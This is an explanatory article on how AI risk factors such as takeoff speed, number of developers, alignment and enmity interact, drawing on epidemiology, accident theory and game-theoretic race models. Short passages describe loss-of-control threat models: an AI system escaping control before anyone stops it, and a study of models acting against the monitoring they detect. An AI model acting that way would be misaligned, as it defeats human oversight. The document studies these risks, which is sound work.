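# When individually manageable AI risk factors become dangerous only in combination

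## What it means for risk factors to interact

A risk factor is a condition that changes the probability or size of a harm. Smoking, for example, is a risk factor for lung cancer. In writing on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the risk factors for harms such as people losing control of a powerful system include how fast AI improves, how many companies build it, and how reliably it does what they intend. Two risk factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. An assessor who looks at each factor separately can then find both tolerable and miss a serious danger that exists only when they are present together.

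Epidemiologists have argued about interaction between risk factors since at least the 1970s, and sociologists of industrial accidents have done so since the 1980s. Their definitions and disagreements apply to AI with little change.

### Three factors, and why an assessor would score them singly

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last years, and according to accounts collected in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, a fast one could be over in months or even minutes. The second factor people usually name is the number of developers. A unipolar world has one dominant developer or AI system, while a multipolar world has several of comparable power. The third factor, alignment quality, is how reliably an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. All three can appear in a single threat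 model, which is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes technical and societal risk factors as underpinning risks ranging from scams to loss of control.

Assessors have good reasons to want a separate score for each risk factor. Ten factors with two levels each need ten judgements if assessors can score them separately, but 1,024 if every combination needs its own score. Separate scoring also lets experts in different fields work independently. Someone who forecasts computing power can assess takeoff speed, an economist can assess market structure, and an engineer can assess alignment.

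*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compares 13 leading AI models on each of three factors behind loss of control before it turns to an overall result. One of those factors, misaligned motive, includes situational awareness, which is roughly a model's ability to recognise where it is running and whether anyone is monitoring it. The models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, a high score that was of little use for distinguishing them. They differed in whether they used this awareness to act against the monitoring, which depends on both the awareness and the tendency to act on it.

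### Four patterns

Call the factors A and B, and let each be absent (0) or present (1). Write p₀₀ for the probability of harm with neither, p₁₀ with A alone, p₀₁ with B alone and p₁₁ with both. The factors are separable if some stated rule gives p₁₁ from the other three. The usual rule is addition: start from p₀₀, add the effect of A (p₁₀ − p₀₀), add the effect of B (p₀₁ − p₀₀). Whatever remains is the interaction. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write it as

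I = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

which is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. This measures interaction on the additive scale, where one compares probabilities by subtracting them and states the result in percentage points. All the numbers in the next four tables are invented. Each is the probability of some catastrophe over a fixed period.

In the first table the factors do not interact.

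| | One developer | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 2% | 9% |
| Fast takeoff | 6% | 13% |

A fast takeoff adds four percentage points in either column and having many developers adds seven in either row, so I = 13 − 6 − 9 + 2 = 0. The interaction is roughly zero like this when the two factors open separate, unlikely routes to harm. For example, a thief might steal a model from one of many laboratories, or a fast takeoff might make an accident unfold too quickly for anyone to stop it. The risks don't add exactly, because independent routes with chances of 4% and 7% coincide 0.28% of the time and a catastrophe counts only once, but this overlap hardly matters when the probabilities are small.

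In the next one, harm takes off only when both factors are present. Such factors are jointly required.

| | Good alignment | Poor alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 1% | 1% |
| Fast takeoff | 1% | 40% |

Here I = 39. An assessor who starts in the safe corner and changes one condition at a time sees no change in risk either time, and concludes that neither condition matters. The usual worry about a fast takeoff has the same structure. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a fast takeoff would leave very little time to solve the problem of controlling AI, unless people had solved it in advance. If that exception holds, a fast takeoff is dangerous only in combination with unsolved alignment. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), mentions people who assume that the risk requires some combination of takeoff conditions, among them an intelligence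 explosion, in which AI-driven feedback makes capabilities grow explosively. In a formal race model described in the next section, two changes that are each harmless alone together produce a 50% risk of disaster.

The opposite pattern gets less attention. Either factor suffices.

| | Good alignment | Poor alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 1% | 40% |
| Fast takeoff | 40% | 42% |

Now I = −37. Adding up the separate effects would give 79%, nearly double the true figure of 42%, so an assessor who scores each factor separately overestimates the risk. But if the world is already in the bottom right corner, slowing the takeoff alone reduces the risk from 42% to 40%, and so does improving alignment alone. An assessor who tested one remedy at a time would dismiss both, although together they reduce the risk to 1%.

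In a reversal, a factor raises the risk at one level of the second factor and lowers it at another.

| | Good alignment | Poor alignment |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 5% | 40% |
| Many developers | 15% | 25% |

These numbers would make sense if well-aligned systems are safest with one careful developer, while badly aligned ones are less dangerous when rivals keep each other in check. (Whether rival AI systems would do so is disputed.) Adding developers then raises the risk by ten points if alignment is good and lowers it by fifteen if alignment is bad, so no single number can describe the effect. An assessor who puts the chance of good alignment at 60% and averages the two effects gets exactly zero, and might drop the factor from the assessment.

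In medicine, one factor can reverse the effect of another. VanderWeele and Knol cite a trial of two breast cancer therapies, one with the drug tamoxifen and one without. Among patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels, more stayed free of disease for three years without tamoxifen, while in every other group more did so with it. A doctor who knew only the average result would choose the worse therapy for the first group.

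### The same numbers on two scales

We can also compare probabilities by dividing them instead of subtracting. This measures effects on the multiplicative scale, where a factor might double or triple the risk. (Some studies use odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities, but for rare harms the two ratios are nearly equal.) Factors that do not interact on this scale satisfy p₁₁/p₀₀ = (p₁₀/p₀₀) × (p₀₁/p₀₀). The same data can show an interaction on one scale and none on the other, and the standard example involves asbestos.

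Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979) followed 17,800 members of a North American insulation workers' union from 1967 to 1976. They compared the men who were first exposed to asbestos more than twenty years earlier, and whose smoking habits they knew, with about 73,000 men from a large American Cancer Society survey. These are the age-standardised lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years, which a Virginia Commonwealth University teaching page reproduces in whole numbers.

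| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11.3 | 58.4 |
| Smokers | 122.6 | 601.6 |

Asbestos alone adds 47.1 deaths to the baseline rate of 11.3, and smoking alone adds 111.3. With no interaction, the exposed smokers should have died of lung cancer at a rate of 11.3 + 47.1 + 111.3 = 169.7. Their actual rate was 601.6. The additive excess is 431.9, or 72% of the lung cancer deaths in that group.

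Asbestos alone multiplies the rate by 5.17 and smoking alone by 10.85, so if their effects multiplied, the two together would raise it by a factor of 56.1. The observed ratio is 601.6/11.3 = 53.2, about 5% lower. On a multiplicative scale, then, there is almost no interaction, and the little there is is negative.

Both verdicts are correct. Two factors that both matter must interact on at least one of the two scales, additive or multiplicative. If they interacted on neither, p₁₁ would equal both p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀ and p₁₀p₀₁/p₀₀. Setting these equal gives (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0, so one of the factors would have no effect. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that the statement "there is an interaction" is relatively uninteresting, since it amounts to saying that both exposures have an effect. The same is true of a claim that two AI risk factors interact if it doesn't specify the scale.

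Two of the patterns don't depend on the choice of scale. A reversal shows up on either scale, because when a difference is below zero, the corresponding ratio is below one. So does what epidemiologists call a pure interaction, where a factor has no effect in one group and some effect in another. For instance, certain genetic variants on chromosome 15 seem to affect lung cancer risk only in people who smoke. The jointly required table above also shows a pure interaction, with 1% in three cells and 40% in the fourth.

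Not all studies since 1979 have found the near-perfect multiplication reported that year. The next table gives risks relative to people with neither exposure, and compares the observed joint risk with the predictions from addition and multiplication. The second row is a smaller data set that VanderWeele and Knol use. The next two rows come from a later study of insulation workers by Markowitz and colleagues, which *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) summarises. The last two are pooled estimates from *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies.

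| Data | Asbestos alone | Smoking alone | Both, observed | Both, if additive | Both, if multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 5.2 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 15.0 | 56.1 |
| VanderWeele and Knol | 6.1 | 8.6 | 40.9 | 13.7 | 52.6 |
| Markowitz and colleagues, workers without asbestosis | 3.6 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| Markowitz and colleagues, workers with asbestosis | 7.4 | 10.3 | 36.8 | 16.7 | 76.2 |
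| Meta-analysis, case-control studies | 1.7 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Meta-analysis, cohort studies | 2.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 17.5 |

In every row the joint figure falls between the sum and the product, closer to the sum in some rows and to the product in others. A larger pooled analysis of case-control studies, *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*, found a joint effect in men that was more than additive and showed no departure from multiplication. Some single studies are inconclusive. The review *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* lists a cohort of Quebec miners with no detectable interaction on either scale. If both exposures cause cancer, there must be an interaction on at least one scale, so the study most likely had too few deaths to detect it.

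The two Markowitz rows are the most instructive for AI because the way smoking and asbestos interacted depended on how heavy the asbestos exposure was. Klebe and colleagues treat asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, mainly as a marker of heavy exposure. The risks from smoking and asbestos roughly added up among workers without asbestosis, but the combined risk was far greater than the sum among workers who had it. Similarly, showing that takeoff speed and the number of developers are separable at today's pace of progress would not show that they are separable at a pace ten times faster.

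### Which scale to use when deciding what to prevent

Suppose an agency can remove asbestos from the surroundings of 100,000 workers for a year, and must choose between smokers and non-smokers. On the 1979 rates, it would prevent 479 deaths among the smokers (601.6 − 122.6) and 47 among the non-smokers (58.4 − 11.3), so it should clearly choose the smokers. Comparing ratios instead would make the non-smokers look like the slightly better target, because asbestos multiplies their risk by 5.2 and the smokers' by 4.9.

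Ratios mislead here because the two groups start from different baselines, and multiplying by five adds more to a large baseline than to a small one. VanderWeele and Knol give another case. Women who carry a mutation called factor V Leiden have about seven times the usual risk of blood clots in the veins. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same ratio in carriers and non-carriers, so on the multiplicative scale the mutation "does not matter" to the decision to take them. But the contraceptives cause many more extra clots per thousand women among carriers, so the mutation matters a great deal when risk is measured that way.

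This is the main reason epidemiologists argue for the additive scale, and most writers on the question now seem to agree. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes the 2007 STROBE statement, a set of reporting guidelines for observational studies, which already described a consensus for using the additive scale in public health and clinical decisions. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work also favours it, partly because it bears on how much disease one could prevent. Yet in a sample of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, 61% assessed interaction in some form and only one reported an additive measure. VanderWeele and Knol attribute this to convenience, since standard software reports the multiplicative measure automatically.

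One good argument for the multiplicative scale is that effects may vary less between settings when stated as ratios. Of 125 meta-analyses in one survey, 59 showed significant variation between studies in risk differences and 44 in odds ratios, though part of that gap may reflect statistical power. The argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because nobody knows the baseline probability of a catastrophe and every estimate has to be applied in a setting other than the one it came from. But deciding which factor to fix still requires converting the ratios back into percentage points. VanderWeele and Knol advise reporting results on both scales.

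### Chains of steps multiply

One explanation for why the effects of smoking and asbestos on cancer risk roughly multiply is that cancer develops in stages and the two agents speed up different ones. In an example that VanderWeele and Knol borrow from earlier epidemiologists, a disease requires two independent stages, each with a 1% chance, so the baseline risk is 0.01%. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk is then 0.02% with only the first exposure, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. The risk ratios multiply exactly. On the additive scale, the combined risk is 0.04 percentage points higher than the sum of the separate effects would predict, or four times the baseline, even though neither exposure affects how the other works.

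Most threat models for AI are chains of steps that must all occur for harm to result. Suppose one has two steps: a system tries to escape control, and nobody stops it in time. Poor alignment makes the first step more likely, and a fast takeoff makes the second more likely. Even if neither factor affects the other's step, their effects on the overall risk multiply, so the same improvement in alignment reduces risk more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. We should expect the combined effect of two factors to exceed the sum of their separate effects when they act on different steps of one chain, and to be close to that sum when they open separate routes to harm. It therefore helps to establish where in the threat model two factors act before asking whether they affect each other.

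If p₁₁ is greater than p₁₀ + p₀₁ (without adding p₀₀ back in), and nothing else explains the differences between the groups, then in some individual cases the harm occurs with both factors but would not have occurred with either one alone. The 1979 rates meet this condition, at 601.6 against 181.0. The two-stage example also meets it, at 0.10% against 0.07%, so even this condition, which is stricter than an excess, does not establish that the two factors physically act on each other.

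### Causes, correlations and shared failures

Calling factors "linked" can mean several things, which have different consequences. One is that one factor causally affects another. A slow takeoff may produce more developers by giving more companies time to catch up. Competition may in turn affect alignment: the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that if avoiding loss of control takes substantial safety work, intense competition may lower the chance that developers do enough of it. Neither effect requires the factors to interact. In the first invented table, the effects on risk simply add. If many developers emerge with 80% probability in a slow takeoff and 20% in a fast one, the overall risk is 7.6% for a slow takeoff and 7.4% for a fast one. A fast takeoff adds four points whatever the number of developers, but slowing down doesn't reduce the overall risk because it makes many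 developers more likely.

Correlation is different again. Two factors may tend to occur together because something else produces both, a surge of investment for example. How much this matters depends on the interaction, and one line of algebra shows how. If a is the separate effect of A and b that of B, the average risk across possible worlds is

p₀₀ + a·P(A) + b·P(B) + I·P(A and B)

Correlation enters only through the last term. When I is zero, that term drops out, and an assessor needs only each factor's own probability. In the table where both factors are required, with each at 50%, the average risk is 10.75% if the factors are independent and 20.5% if they always occur together. In the table where either suffices, the average falls from 30.75% to 21.5% if they always occur together, because more cases then have neither factor.

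Correlation also makes interaction hard to measure. If fast progress and many developers always occur together, nobody can observe the effect of either one alone. A factorial experiment avoids this by deliberately varying two or more factors and testing their combinations. Without one, a factor that seems to modify another's effect may only be correlated with the one that actually does. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that works better in people with one hair colour because hair colour is correlated with a gene that affects the response, so dyeing patients' hair would not make the drug work better. Similarly, someone who found competition more harmful where AI companies were secretive would not know from that alone whether openness would reduce the harm or whether secrecy merely accompanied weak regulation.

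Safeguards that fail together are a case of correlation, though people often mistake them for interaction. If two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and harm occurs only when both fail, the risk is 1% if the failures are independent and 10% if the same cause always disables both. The rule connecting failures to harm is the same in both cases, and only the frequency of the double failure changes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) is an exploratory review of some alignment techniques and how their failure modes might overlap. It recommends that researchers prefer techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the leading ones. The arithmetic supports this, since a second safeguard that shares the first one's weakness adds little protection, however well it performs when tested alone.

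### Small failures in complex systems

The idea that disasters grow out of combinations of trivial faults owes much to the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow and his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow described two properties of dangerous technologies. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot easily foresee or follow. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part passes quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. He argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which several small, manageable failures combine in a way that nobody on duty understands while it is happening. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built. In his theory, complexity and tight coupling are themselves risk factors that must occur together, because failures have to combine unexpectedly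 and also spread too fast to be stopped.

Perrow did not think better management would get rid of the problem either. Complex systems need decentralised control so that people close to a fault can improvise, but tightly coupled systems need central control so that everyone acts in step. He thought an organisation could not have both. Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because each is another part that can fail and confuse operators. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges left the operators knowing less than before.

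*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies the theory to AI because automated systems now interact with people and with one another in real time. Its history of the problem begins with adaptive controllers, which keep an industrial process steady by continually re-estimating how the process behaves. If the process stays calm for long enough, the incoming signal carries too little information for good estimates, the estimates drift, and the controller suddenly begins to oscillate. The oscillation makes the signal informative again, the estimates recover, and calm returns. The failure requires both adaptation and a long calm period, since an adaptive controller works well while the signal stays informative, and a fixed controller has no estimates that can drift. Designers could not predict the failure because it appeared only once the controller was running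 the real plant.

The main criticism of Perrow came from researchers who studied organisations that do dangerous, complicated work with remarkably few accidents. Their high reliability theory attributes these records to redundancy, constant training, and a culture of watching for trouble. It also offers a way around Perrow's dilemma, in which people on the spot make the decisions while shared goals and habits keep those decisions aligned. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two camps, which adds an objection about time. Even if every such system would eventually fail, "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait is longer than the system's working life. This is a serious objection to a theory of risk, because a prediction that an accident will happen at some unspecified date fits any safety record and doesn't help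 an assessor estimate the probability for the next ten years.

Perrow's account survives in a narrower and more useful form. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a list of component failure rates does not show which of these are dangerous. Engineers look for each minimal dangerous set, a set of conditions that are dangerous together but not if any one is removed. Their classic tool is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its combinations of causes. In their reconciliation, Shrivastava and colleagues add that the dangerous sets change over time. Staff in a safe organisation take shortcuts that do no harm for years, and the parts of the system slowly become less coordinated. Then an emergency requires close coordination again, and the people running the system find that they can no longer provide it.

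## Race models: how many developers, how hostile, how well informed

Economists and political scientists often study competition with small mathematical games. The analyst describes the situation with a few numbers and works out what each competitor would do if it acted rationally in its own interest. Such models suit questions about how factors interact because the analyst can change two numbers separately and then together, which nobody can do with the real AI industry. The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

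### A race with one winner

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winning team's s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

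A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution raises its score by 1. If μ is 10, that advantage is small compared with the differences in ability between teams. If μ is 0.5, a completely reckless team beats every fully careful one.

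Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. They thought this case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

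Suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This figure doesn't depend on the number of teams: with more rivals a team is less often in contention, but the scores near the top are closer together, and the two effects cancel. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The cost arises if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that case it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, so the expected cost is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

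s = μ/(en)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the risk of disaster is zero when μ ≥ en, and 1 − μ/(en) when μ < en.

Enmity increases what a team gains by cutting corners. With more teams, each team wins less often and so is harmed less often by its own recklessness. Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, and their combined effect depends on μ.

| | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 4 |
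|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Four teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Interaction (percentage points) | −25 | +50 | 0 |

The middle column is the example promised earlier, in which doubling either the number of teams or the enmity adds no risk, but doubling both produces a 50% risk. A team can't be more than completely careful, so the temptation to cut corners can grow for a while before any team gives in to it. Either change alone uses up exactly this slack, so the second has its full effect.

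At that corner, where the risk is 50%, either merging the four teams into two or halving the enmity brings the risk back to zero, so doing both doesn't reduce it further.

In the first column, there is no safety margin at the start. Each change alone produces a 50% risk, so adding the two effects would predict 100%, but the actual risk is 75%. If we instead compare the chances of *avoiding* disaster as ratios, each doubling halves that chance and there is no interaction. In the last column, capability matters so much that neither factor has any effect, separately or together. So even in this simple case, an assessor who knew the number of teams and their enmity would also need to know μ to say whether the two interact, and in which direction.

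### When each team knows only its own strength

The number of teams has a less predictable effect when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win and can take precautions, while a weak one has to take risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability x below T = e(n − 1) + 1 chooses safety x/T. Teams at or above T choose the maximum safety of 1 and take no risk. The chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)T) if μ is below T, and Tⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

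At enmity 0.5, the threshold is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. When μ = 2, moving from two teams to five raises the risk from about 19% to 44%. When μ = 4, the same change lowers it slightly, from about 4.7% to 4.0%. The effect reverses at a μ of about 3.8.

Armstrong and colleagues explain it by noting that only weak teams take risks. The most capable team always wins, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. But extra teams also raise the capability threshold below which a team cuts corners. With five teams and μ = 2, the threshold is 3, which is above the highest possible capability, so every team cuts corners.

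At μ = 4 the balance is closer than their explanation suggests. The winner falls below the threshold more often with five teams (24% of the time) than with two (14%). But the best of five teams usually falls only a little below it, and the average risk in those cases is 17%, compared with 33% for two teams. By μ = 6 the winner also falls below the threshold less often with five teams, and the risk is 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for two.

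On these numbers, the reversal does little to weaken the general advice to have fewer developers. At enmity 0.5, having five teams instead of two raises the risk by nearly 26 percentage points when μ = 2, and never lowers it by more than about 1.7 points at any μ. The advice is wrong only where the risk is already small. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the divided teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

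### Whether secrecy helps depends on enmity

In the third case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the outcome depends on the lead Δ of the strongest team over the second. To match the leader's score, the second team would have to choose a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the second team gets s − Δ by winning and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. It has no reason to compete if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the leader can be as safe as Δ/e without losing. The leader's precautions therefore shrink with its lead, from complete safety when it is far ahead to almost none when the second team is close behind.

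Averaging over all the possible leads gives the overall risk. The next table does this for two teams with μ = 2.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

Complete ignorance is safest throughout. Of the other two conditions, openness is safer below an enmity of about 0.29 and secrecy is safer above it. Because of this second reversal, the report's own summary, that the danger grows the more teams know about each other, is too strong.

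With full knowledge and an enmity of 0.1, a lead of only 0.1 makes the leader completely safe, but with private knowledge the threshold T never falls below 1, however friendly the teams are. A weak team that hardly minds losing will still cut corners, because otherwise an even weaker and more reckless team might win.

The switching point also depends on μ. As capability becomes more important, the risk under private knowledge falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, because danger requires all n teams to be weak. The risk under full knowledge falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ, because danger requires only that the top two be close. At enmity 0.1, openness stops being the safer choice once μ exceeds about 4.1. Whether adding a team raises or lowers the risk depends on both μ and whether the teams know each other's capabilities. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five slightly reduces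 the risk if capabilities are private but raises it from 12.0% to 26.5% if they are public.

Of these conditions, enmity looks like the easiest for policy to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by firms to give a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing the race then harms a firm less, which works like a reduction in enmity. In the paper's main example (two firms, μ = 2, enmity 0.5, full knowledge during the race), a pledge of all such profits removes the risk entirely. Firms gain from the pledge as long as they see money going to those causes as no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. That limit rises as more firms join the race. With enough firms, it becomes rational for a firm to sign a pledge to causes it likes less than it likes its rivals. The pledge is therefore worth more to firms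 when another risk factor, the number of developers, is high, and an assessment that held that number fixed would miss this.

### The cliff at the finish line

All these results assume that the highest score always wins, even if the lead is one part in a billion. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, attributes the race to the bottom in a simple two-player version to this assumption. A team slightly behind its rival can turn certain defeat into certain victory by reducing safety by a tiny amount, so each team keeps cutting safety a little further than the other. The post notes that the 2013 model has a very similar jump in the chance of winning.

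The objection also implies a different explanation of why ignorance was so safe. A team that doesn't know its rivals' scores can't tell at what point a small cut in safety would turn a loss into a win, so a small cut raises its chance of winning only slightly, as it would if luck played a part in the race. One commenter on the post concluded that anything that makes the chance of winning change more gradually should help, and that real races are mostly like this already, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company can do very well by coming second. If that is right, there's little reason to fear openness in particular.

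The post replaces the jump with a general rule for smooth races. A team should move effort from safety to speed only if the relative loss of safety, divided by the relative gain in its chance of winning, is smaller than the relative loss it expects if the other side wins. That expected loss depends on how much the team dislikes its rival's goals and how careful the rival is. A team should slow down if its rival is much more careful, but even a team with no enmity may have reason to speed up if its rival is reckless. In one worked example, such a team should speed up whenever its chance of winning is below 25%. A commenter corrected the example's arithmetic, and the author agreed.

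*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) modifies the 2013 model so that a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. Two states race for a dangerous technology, with capability, safety and enmity defined as before. A state whose score leads by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 version. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time.

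They find that risk almost always rises with decisiveness, since cutting corners is pointless if luck decides the result. Decisiveness (m) also affects whether secrecy or openness is safer. With μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, openness is safer, even between bitter rivals. Two states that know they are evenly matched have the most to gain from a small edge, so they respond most strongly when luck makes that edge less valuable. In a secret race, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and their incentives change more slowly as luck matters more.

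This overturns much of the earlier claim about information. The 2013 result is still correct for races that the best-prepared side is certain to win, but as advice for actual races it needs a further condition, because high enmity alone doesn't make secrecy safer. The finding about complete ignorance still holds, since Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge. But a government could probably do little with this finding, because developers can't unlearn how capable they are.

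A short calculation from their assumptions shows that removing the cliff does not remove the interaction between risk factors. Take two states that know they are equally capable. Near a tie, cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, which is worth εmes/4. The expected loss from the added risk is ε/2, because each state wins half the time. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = 2/(me), so there is no risk until the product of decisiveness and enmity exceeds 2. With m = 2 and enmity 0.5, the risk is zero. Doubling either one leaves it at zero, and doubling both raises it to 50%. These are the same four numbers as in the middle column of the first table, with decisiveness in place of the number of teams. In the 2013 model, these two states would have abandoned every precaution at any enmity above zero, so smoothing helps a great deal. But it leaves the slack that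 makes the two factors jointly required.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model races in which the loser can cause a disaster by testing dangerous technology along the way. The risk then depends on both sides' precautions, and each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. In the version where neither state knows its capability, splitting responsibility equally halves the safety that both choose at enmity 1, but reduces it by only a quarter at enmity 0.5, provided that neither was fully safe before. In simulations with full knowledge, they report a three-way interaction in which enmity does more harm when the race is decisive and the loser's safety affects the risk than when only one of these conditions holds.

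Their historical examples cover the four combinations of a large or small gap with secrecy or public knowledge. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was far behind in long-range missiles, after Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". It built rapidly, and by 1961 had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. That large supposed gap, under secrecy, produced a dangerous race. When the gap is large and public, as it is for most states without nuclear weapons, the weaker side usually doesn't compete. With small gaps the pattern was reversed. The public launch of Sputnik started the space race, while South Africa's secret nuclear programme set off no race with its rivals. These cases fit the idea that secrecy reverses the effect of a gap, but they are a weak test, because there is only one for each combination and the researchers picked them to illustrate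 the model. In the missile case, the country that thought it was far behind was also actually ahead.

The smooth version also allows more than two developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models N laboratories that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model supports the assumption that more developers mean more risk, though the reason depends on how one counts the hazard. If the total hazard at a given research effort is the same however many laboratories share it, each extra competitor makes all of them race harder. If every laboratory brings its own hazard, each may do less research as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

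Gan also tries to estimate how much each of two causes of racing contributes to the risk: the contest for the prize, and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. Because the causes interact, the shares depend on which is removed first. In a scenario where racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap between the racing risk and the risk under a common speed limit. The average over both orders is 44%, which implies that removing the contest second closes only about 19%. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger gives extra weight to every private benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

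Openness in the 2013 model means that teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas in Gan's model it means that laboratories publish their findings on how to make AI more capable. If all of them did so immediately and completely, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together. A permanent tie is the most dangerous situation in the 2013 model but the safest in Gan's, because being reckless no longer puts a laboratory ahead. Gan concedes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, laboratories hold some research back, and foreign rivals read them too.

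### Is a close race more dangerous than a lopsided one?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines relative position directly. In its model, two players move up at random through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In every period, each player decides whether to wait or deploy, and if it deploys, how powerful a version to use. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives a player a better chance of winning, but also a greater chance of disaster, than deploying a weaker version it understands well. At the third level the technology is completely safe, which gives players a reason to wait. Where the game has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the least risk.

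Whether a tie is safer than a gap also depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's cruder technology works. Over a range of conditions, it depends on the product of the two, much as the product of enmity and the number of teams matters in the 2013 model.

| Enmity × performance of the cruder technology | What the laggard does | Safer situation |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Waits, as does the leader | No risk in either |
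| Intermediate | Waits until it catches up | Gap |
| High | Deploys at once and gambles | Tie |

In the last row, a player that falls behind uses technology it barely understands because it has a fair chance of winning and would hate to lose. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk falls. The laggard takes the risk only if its enmity is high enough and its technology is of some use. If either condition is missing, it waits, however strong the other factor is. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a short cut.

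This contradicts the 2013 model with full knowledge, in which a smaller lead always means less safety unless the lead is still large enough for complete safety. The models disagree because their assumptions differ. In the 2013 model, a team that is far enough behind can't win even by dropping all its precautions, and no team can wait for safer technology. In the later model, a team that is behind always has some chance of winning, and teams can choose to wait. Which model is closer to the competition between AI developers is an empirical question, though the later one seems more realistic in always giving the team that is behind some chance.

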